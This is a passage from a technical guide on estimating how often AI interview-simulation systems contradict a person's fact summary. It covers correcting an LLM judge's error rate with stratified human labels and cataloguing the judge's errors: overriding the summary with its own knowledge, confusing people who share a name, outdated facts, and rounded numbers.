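The following procedure combines these methods for one system. An evaluator who wants to compare several systems should repeat it for each of them.

1. Finish the judge's prompt and score all the responses. If people's labels helped to improve the prompt, use new responses for the validation sample, since the judge will look better on the old ones.
2. Separate the flagged responses from the unflagged ones and draw at random from each group, for example 150 flagged and 450 unflagged. Take them from as many people as possible, and record the size of both groups in the full data.
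3. Write down the labelling rules, including those for refusals, opinions and small errors in dates. Have two annotators practise on about 20 other responses and discuss their disagreements.
4. Shuffle the sample and give both annotators the question, the response and the whole fact summary. Hide the judge's label, its explanation and the name of the system.
5. Have a third person settle the disagreements, but keep the original labels so that kappa between the annotators can be calculated.
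6. Work out the share of contradictions in each group and weight it by the group's share of the full data.
7. Publish all four counts of the confusion matrix, along with the raw ratio, the corrected ratio and its confidence interval.

Suppose the judge flagged 7.1% of all responses. The annotators confirm 105 of the 150 flagged responses (70%) and find nine contradictions among the 450 others (2%). The corrected ratio is

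0.071 × 70% + 0.929 × 2% = 6.8%

The corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.7 points, compared with 1.0 if people had labelled 600 random responses and ignored the judge. From the same numbers, the judge's estimated sensitivity is 73% and its specificity 98% in the full data. Each contradiction found among the unflagged responses adds about 0.2 points to the estimate, while each confirmed flag adds 0.05, so most of the labelling should go to unflagged responses.

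Even 600 labels per system give an imprecise comparison. If two systems each have a standard error of 0.7 points and separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference extends almost 2 points on either side. GPT-4o's ratios for the best and worst of InterviewSim's systems are 1.4 points apart, and confirming a true difference of that size would take well over 1,000 labels per system. If that is too expensive, the evaluator can publish the corrected ratios without ranking the two systems.

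## Errors judges make about facts of a person's life

Correcting the contradiction ratio for a judge's errors does not explain them. Some causes are specific to facts about people. The judge may have prior information about a celebrity, two people may share a name, and jobs, marriages and opinions change. Some resulting errors raise the ratio and others lower it, so they can cancel out in the total and still distort a comparison between two systems or two people.

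### Overriding the fact summary

Judges learn about many public figures in training. When this information differs from the fact summary, a judge may use it anyway, even if instructed to use only the summary. For example, a judge that learned an actor was born in 1982 may label a sentence giving that year as entailed, even though the summary gives a different year.

| Birth year in the summary | Response | Correct label | Label if the judge follows its own knowledge | Effect on the ratio |
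|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | "I was born in 1984" | Entailment | Contradiction | Raises it |
| 1984 | "I was born in 1982" | Contradiction | Entailment | Lowers it |
| None | "I was born in 1984" | Neutral | Contradiction | Raises it |
| None | "I was born in 1982" | Neutral | Entailment | None |

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges do this in *Judging Against the Reference* by giving 13 judges deliberately wrong reference answers. They took questions from four datasets and replaced each correct reference with a different name or term. They then wrote two full-sentence answers to each question, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. Each judge graded both answers against both references. A judge that follows the reference accepts the answer that matches it, even if that answer is false. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

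Some replacements were random and others plausible. For a question whose answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the random replacement was Joyce John II, who is not a footballer, and the plausible one was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. The table shows how many points of accuracy six of the judges lost on their worst dataset when the reference changed.

| Judge | Largest loss, random replacement | Largest loss, plausible replacement |
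|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 1.3 |

GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, no better than guessing. Its most common mistake was rejecting an answer that matched the replaced reference, as in the first row of the table about the actor. Llama's accuracy fell to 36.2%, so it must also have accepted some answers that the reference ruled out, as in the second row.

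Errors in real fact summaries are usually plausible, such as a wrong year or a former job, so the last column is the better guide. On PopQA, which consists largely of "who" questions, GPT-4o lost 27.1 points with random replacements and 10.9 with plausible ones.

Two further results indicate that the judge's own knowledge causes the loss. The loss almost disappeared when the replacement was the answer the judge would have given, so the judges could do the task when nothing conflicted with their knowledge. The loss was also larger when the replacement was a famous person, such as Elizabeth II, than when it was someone obscure. Lee and colleagues suggest that a judge has more associations with a famous name and so registers the conflict more strongly.

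Changing the prompt helped GPT-4o only partly. A firmer instruction to use the reference cut the loss by 30% to 40% with random replacements, but by only 5% to 14% with plausible ones. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the loss with random replacements on three of the four datasets, but reduced it with plausible replacements on all four (from 10.9 points to 2.3 on PopQA). Asking for the reasoning before the label therefore probably helps with typical summary errors. Larger models were not consistently more reliable than smaller ones from the same family.

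All of these tests used short reference answers to single questions. A fact summary with 40 statements could worsen the problem by making the relevant statement less prominent, or reduce it because the other statements make the summary more credible. None of the 13 judges was a Claude or Gemini model, so the results cover only one of InterviewSim's three judges, GPT-4o.

If a judge overrides the fact summary with what it learned in training, interview data could look less useful than it is. A system given only a person's name tends to repeat what language models have generally learned about that person, and a judge that has learned the same things may miss the errors. A system given the person's interviews is more likely to produce details that the judge marks as wrong. This may be another reason why retrieval shows so little benefit in InterviewSim when GPT-4o is the judge, although a judge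 has often learned nothing about the details in a recent interview.

A simple test for overriding is to replace the person's name, and any identifying details such as album titles, with invented ones in the summary, the question and the response. The summary and response still agree or conflict as before, so the labels should not change. If more labels change than between two runs on the same text, the judge is probably using outside information about the person. The direction of the changes shows whether this information raises or lowers the contradiction ratio.

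### Whether newer judges override less

Although GPT-5's small losses suggest that the bias is disappearing, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) warn in *Task Matters* that it may be stronger in the most advanced models. They base this mainly on GPT-5.2, a later model than GPT-5.

The main experiment tested how models answer questions, not how they judge answers. The researchers first found questions on which a model held a consistent belief. They then gave it a passage that matched the belief, plausibly contradicted it, or was absurd. One absurd passage attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party. In one task, the model had to choose the answer given in the passage and ignore its own beliefs. GPT-5.2 was about 31 points less accurate with absurd passages than with passages that matched its beliefs, the largest drop of the six models.

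This is evidence that a recent model can fail to set aside its prior knowledge. But fact summaries rarely contain anything as absurd as the dance party, and choosing an answer to a question is harder than checking whether two answers match.

The researchers' other argument is weaker. In a second task, the model had to ignore the passage and answer from memory. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the passage was a plausible contradiction. A judge that relied on text it should ignore would follow the fact summary too readily rather than override it.

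Sun and colleagues tested one judge, GPT-4o, against people on 50 examples. Cohen's kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o and people, and 0.90 among people. In one disagreement, the question was whether someone can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was yes. The response also said yes, but it repeated the passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked the response incorrect because the advice was wrong and dangerous.

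The swapped-reference experiments are the better evidence about judges because they tested GPT-5 as a judge. Their results suggest that some newer models likely override a short reference much less than GPT-4o does. This may not hold for every newer model, so it is still worth running the name-changing test on the judge in use.

### Choosing a direction when neutral is correct

A judge can also label a response entailment or contradiction when the summary doesn't settle the matter. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studied this with fact-checking judges that had four labels: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough evidence. For the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, the evidence included a general refutation for healthy people and a qualification about long-term N95 use by people with lung disease. The dataset's label was conflicting evidence, but a panel of three judges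 chose refuted, with an average confidence of 96%.

Xu then tested four newer judges one at a time. The table shows how often each chose supported or refuted when the correct label was one of the other two. AVeriTeC contains real claims with evidence collected by people, while VitaminC-Mixed contains artificial conflicts made by joining a supporting sentence to a refuting one.

| Judge | AVeriTeC, conflicting | AVeriTeC, not enough | VitaminC-Mixed, conflicting | VitaminC-Mixed, not enough |
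|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 38.0% | 42.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% | 24.0% | 44.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |

When Xu asked the judges in a separate conversation whether the evidence contained material on both sides, they often identified the conflict. GPT-5.6 Terra quoted evidence from both sides in 29 of the 44 AVeriTeC cases where it had wrongly chosen one, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. The other two judges did too poorly on control cases for this test to be informative. The errors may be because training rewards a confident guess more than an admission of uncertainty, a possibility Xu mentions but doesn't test.

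These figures depend on the datasets' own labels, which Xu planned to have people check, but that check was never completed. In a trial round, two reviewers labelled 20 claims, and they never both considered the same claim truly conflicting. The AVeriTeC figures for missing evidence come from only 35 claims, so a few different verdicts would change them noticeably. Xu also turned off or minimized the judges' reasoning, and they might do better with more.

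Only part of Xu's result applies to entailment, neutral and contradiction. The conflicting label has no direct equivalent, because a fact summary should rarely contain evidence on both sides. Missing evidence is closer to neutral, but the evidence in a fact-checking dataset is at least about the claim. Many responses about a person concern something the summary never mentions, so neutral should be easier to choose. Xu's figures count wrong choices in both directions, but only wrong contradictions affect the ratio.

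Even a lower error rate would matter, because so many responses should be neutral. Suppose 60 of 100 responses should be neutral, and the judge mislabels 20% of them, half as entailment and half as contradiction. The six false contradictions would add six percentage points to the contradiction ratio. GPT-4o's ratios in InterviewSim are only 5.7% to 7.1%, so it can't be making this error that often unless nearly all its contradictions are false. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratios are 12% to 20%, so it could be making the error that often even if many of its contradictions are correct.

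The prompt can prevent many of these errors. Xu's main prompt defined the conflicting label in detail and included three worked examples. A shorter prompt, which only named the four labels and glossed each in a few words, raised the error rate on AVeriTeC's conflicting claims to between 59% and 64%. When the prompt kept the definition and main instruction but dropped the worked examples, the two proprietary judges did about as well as before, but the two open models did worse. InterviewSim's rule to prefer neutral when uncertain is therefore useful, and an evaluator using a small open judge should add examples.

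Listing the evidence on each side before choosing a label made three of the four judges less likely to wrongly choose a side. But it also raised the rate at which GPT-5.6 Terra mislabeled one-sided evidence as conflicting, from 9% to 20%. A high confidence threshold was not much help, because the panel's average confidence was 90% when it wrongly chose a side and 93% when it was right to choose one.

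If a summary contradicts itself, the judge has to detect the contradiction before it can choose neutral. *WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) contains 253 questions to which two Wikipedia passages give different answers. In 36% of them, a reader has to infer the conflict. For example, one passage gives the number of survivors of the *Lusitania*, while the other gives only the 1,959 people on board and the 1,195 deaths, which implies 764 survivors. The models of the time rarely reported both answers. Llama 3 70B did so correctly in 10% of cases, and in 44% when the prompt warned that the passages might conflict. For conflicts that required reasoning, the warning raised its score only from 6% to 18%. Current models are much better at such arithmetic, but these results are another reason to resolve conflicts in the summary before scoring.

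To test for unjustified labels, an evaluator can take responses that the judge labelled entailment or contradiction, delete the relevant statement from the summary, and run the judge again. If Dana Reyes's summary no longer mentions her first album, the judge should label "My first album came out in 2012" neutral. The error rate is the share of responses that keep their old label. With a famous person, the judge may keep the label because it learned the fact in training, so the evaluator should use invented names in this test.

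### People with the same name

Dick Hanley is the name of both a swimmer and an American football figure. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked Llama 2 13B for a biography of Dick Hanley, and it described one man with the swimmer's birth date, in 1936, and the football figure's death date, in 1970. Wikipedia supports each fact separately, so the biography gets a FActScore of 100%, although no such man existed.

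Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, checks the facts in three steps:

1. It groups facts that a reader would take to be about the same person.
2. It finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group.
3. It checks every fact in a group against that page alone.

The score is still the percentage of supported facts. In the Hanley biography, all the facts form a single group, so the swimmer's page can support the birth date but not the death date. A biography of John Hemming that combined facts about three men scored 100% on FActScore and 71% on D-FActScore.

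The researchers collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia (4.6 on average), and gave the models search results that could mix people with the same name. Human annotators then scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |

Scores were roughly 8 to 16 points lower on D-FActScore than on FActScore for the two open models, which often merged several people into one. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person. Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore, so ignoring namesakes reversed their order. An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the models in the same order as human raters did, but it measured a drop of only 9 points for Llama, about half the drop the raters found.

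All of these models are old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models. Matching a claim to the right person is still a problem, however, as Metropolitansky and Larson's example of the two Millers shows.

A fact summary about one person prevents the Hanley error as long as every statement is about that person. Facts about someone else are most likely to get in when a model collects them from the web. Suppose another Dana Reyes is an architect born in 1971, and her birth year replaces 1984 in the musician's summary. The judge then labels the correct response "I was born in 1984" a contradiction, which raises the contradiction ratio. If a system also confuses the two women and answers 1971, the judge labels that wrong answer entailment, which lowers the ratio.

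InterviewSim reduces this risk with human review. Annotators checked the speaker's identity, among other things, in about 32,000 interview records and kept 73.5% of the records. Individual annotators were 83% to 98% accurate, so some mistakes may have remained. Speakers can also be confused within an interview, because GPT-4.1 decided who said what. If it assigned a host's remark about her own children to the guest, the guest's summary could list those children as the guest's.

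A summary may have merged two people with the same name if it contains statements that are unlikely to be about one person, such as two birth years or overlapping careers in different countries. Beginning the summary with a short description, such as "Dana Reyes, the musician born in Leeds in 1984", can help prevent confusion. To test the judge, an evaluator can write responses that contain a namesake's facts. The judge should label those facts contradiction where they conflict with the summary and neutral where the summary doesn't mention them. An entailment label suggests that the judge or the summary has merged the two people.

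### Facts and opinions that change

InterviewSim's fact summaries come from newer interviews than the ones the systems see, so a judge can label a statement a contradiction when it was true at the time of the older interview. Suppose Dana said in a 2013 interview that she had one child, and later had a second. A system that relies on the 2013 interview says, "I have one child." The summary lists two children, so the judge labels the statement a contradiction.

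If the question is about the present, the judge is right to mark an outdated answer as a contradiction. But the ratio counts that answer the same as an invented child, though the two errors are different. Outdated answers raise the ratio most for systems that rely on old material. The interviews in InterviewSim span decades, so an earlier answer may be many years out of date.

If outdated answers cause many contradictions, using recent interviews should lower the contradiction ratio. InterviewSim's hybrid system, which replaces half of the 100 retrieved answers with recent ones, is a weak test of this. It lowers the ratio under all three judges, but by only 0.1 to 0.6 points. Either outdated answers are uncommon or 50 recent answers are too few to correct them.

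Judges also make errors about time. If an interviewer asks Dana what she ate as a student, "mostly bacon sandwiches" does not contradict a summary that lists her as vegetarian since 2015. A judge that ignores the date may label it a contradiction, which raises the contradiction ratio. The opposite error is to excuse a false statement because it might be true at another time. "I'm single" should be a contradiction if the summary lists a wedding in 2019 and the same marriage as of the latest interview, but a judge might assume that the couple has separated since. InterviewSim's lenient rule about opinions could encourage this error if a judge also applies it to facts.

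Some statements have no clear label without a date. In the trial round for Xu's human check, one reader read the 20 claims without their evidence and found nine too vague to be definitely true or false. Four of the nine lacked a date or period.

A judge's own knowledge can also be out of date. For example, a judge may still associate an actor with a former spouse and reject a response that names the new one. The swapped-reference experiments are fairly reassuring here, because the 13 judges accepted a changed reference more readily for facts that change quickly, perhaps because their beliefs about such facts were weaker. They accepted changes least readily for facts that never change, so a judge may be more likely to override a corrected birthplace than a new job.

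The evaluator can use the older interviews to separate outdated answers from inventions. For each contradiction, the evaluator searches the earlier answers for one that supports the response. If 15 of 60 contradictions have such support, the system repeated old information in up to a quarter of them, and the other 45 are probably inventions or errors. This is an estimate, since an invented answer can match an old one by chance.

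To find the judge's errors about time, an evaluator can write pairs of questions that differ only in time period, such as "What do you eat?" and "What did you eat as a student?" The judge should label the same response differently for each question. The judge's prompt should also include the interview date, so that "ten years ago" refers to a definite year.

### Rounding and precision

People rarely give exact figures in conversation, but some judges mark rounded figures as false. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data*, Devasier, Putta and colleagues (2026) had a language model write sentences about economic and social statistics and allowed it to round the numbers. Two judges then checked each sentence against the data. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, marked any sentence with rounding as false until the researchers changed the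 prompt to allow small differences.

The other judge, a large Qwen3 model, marked about 5% of the sentences false, mostly for minor rounding. Llama, with the revised prompt, accepted 86% of the same sentences. The sentences contain official statistics with many digits, so they offer more to round than a typical biography. But the same problem arises when a musician mentions record sales, concert audiences or years on the road.

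A judge raises the contradiction ratio if it is too strict about numbers and lowers it if it is too tolerant. No single margin works for every number, since a 5% difference is trivial for the size of an audience but amounts to about a century for the year 2011. Treating hedged and exact numbers differently is better. If the summary gives 43 guitars, "about forty" should be labeled entailment and "exactly forty" contradiction. The prompt should specify how to label a plain "forty".

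Answers can also be broader or narrower than the summary. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, wrote rules for these cases for a judge that marked answers correct or incorrect. The rules accept a broader answer for religion and occupation, so "Islam" passes when the reference is Sunni Islam, but treat one as too vague for cities, countries, citizenship and languages. A narrower answer, such as Catholicism when the reference is Christianity, passes only if the judge can confirm that it is true of the person.

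These rules need some changes for a contradiction ratio. A vague answer, even about a city, is not a contradiction. Confirming a narrower answer requires the judge's own knowledge of the person, which brings back the problem of overriding. With three labels, neutral is the better choice. The table shows some examples, assuming the summary also has these statements about Dana.

| Statement in the summary | Response | Label |
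|---|---|---|
| She was born in Leeds | "I was born in Yorkshire" | Entailment |
| She is a Christian | "I'm a Catholic" | Neutral |
| She is a British citizen | "I have a Spanish passport" | Neutral |
| She works as a musician | "I'm a teacher" | Neutral |
| Her only job is as a musician | "I also teach two days a week" | Contradiction |

Judging the first row requires knowing that Leeds is in Yorkshire, so a prompt should not forbid all outside knowledge. A better instruction is to use general knowledge but no remembered facts about this person.

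The next three rows involve facts that can have more than one true value or a more specific one. Manev deliberately included such cases, among them the chess player Boris Spassky's French citizenship. When four models answered the same questions in six languages, their answers varied most for occupation and city of origin, and least for capital cities. Some of these answers may have been wrong, but the variation suggests that descriptions of people leave more room for different answers than many other facts do, and that a judge expecting a single value will report too many contradictions.

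An evaluator can test all of this with a few dozen short cases. The evaluator takes one statement, such as the one about the 2011 album, and writes an exact version, a rounded one, one that is off by a year, a broader one and a narrower one. The evaluator then decides the correct label for each before running the judge. The results show whether the prompt needs a rule about tolerance, and for which kinds of fact.

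### Famous and little-known people

When the person is famous, the main danger is that the judge will use facts that aren't in the summary. It may override a summary statement with them, or label a false detail a contradiction when the summary doesn't mention the subject. The second error brings the ratio closer to the truth, but it also means that ratios for famous people aren't comparable with those for everyone else, because the judge checks responses about famous people against more facts.

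The evidence for this difference is indirect. In the swapped-reference experiments, the famous person was the replacement answer, not the subject of the question. They show that a judge reacts more strongly to a familiar name, but they don't measure how much errors increase when the whole summary is about a celebrity.

When a person is little known, the judge will probably follow the summary more closely because it has little prior information that could override it. But the summary is often short, so more responses should be labeled neutral, and a judge that avoids that label has more chances to make errors. Any prior information the judge does have may be about a better-known person with the same name.

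A judge may also be more likely to label a claim a contradiction when it lacks the knowledge to check it. Devasier and colleagues had a smaller Qwen3 model classify claims about statistics as true or false without access to the data. The model called 87% of the true claims false, yet when the number in a claim was hidden, it could supply the exact figure only 2% of the time. It had to choose true or false, so a judge with a neutral label should do better. But if a judge treats unfamiliar details as false, true details about obscure people will raise the contradiction ratio.

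The judge therefore has to be tested separately on famous and little-known people. For famous people, the most useful test is to change the names, because this removes the knowledge that causes the error. For little-known people, it is better to check that every source concerns the right person, then delete statements from the summary and see whether the judge switches to neutral. An evaluator who corrects the ratio needs separate estimates of the judge's error rates for each group, just as for different systems.
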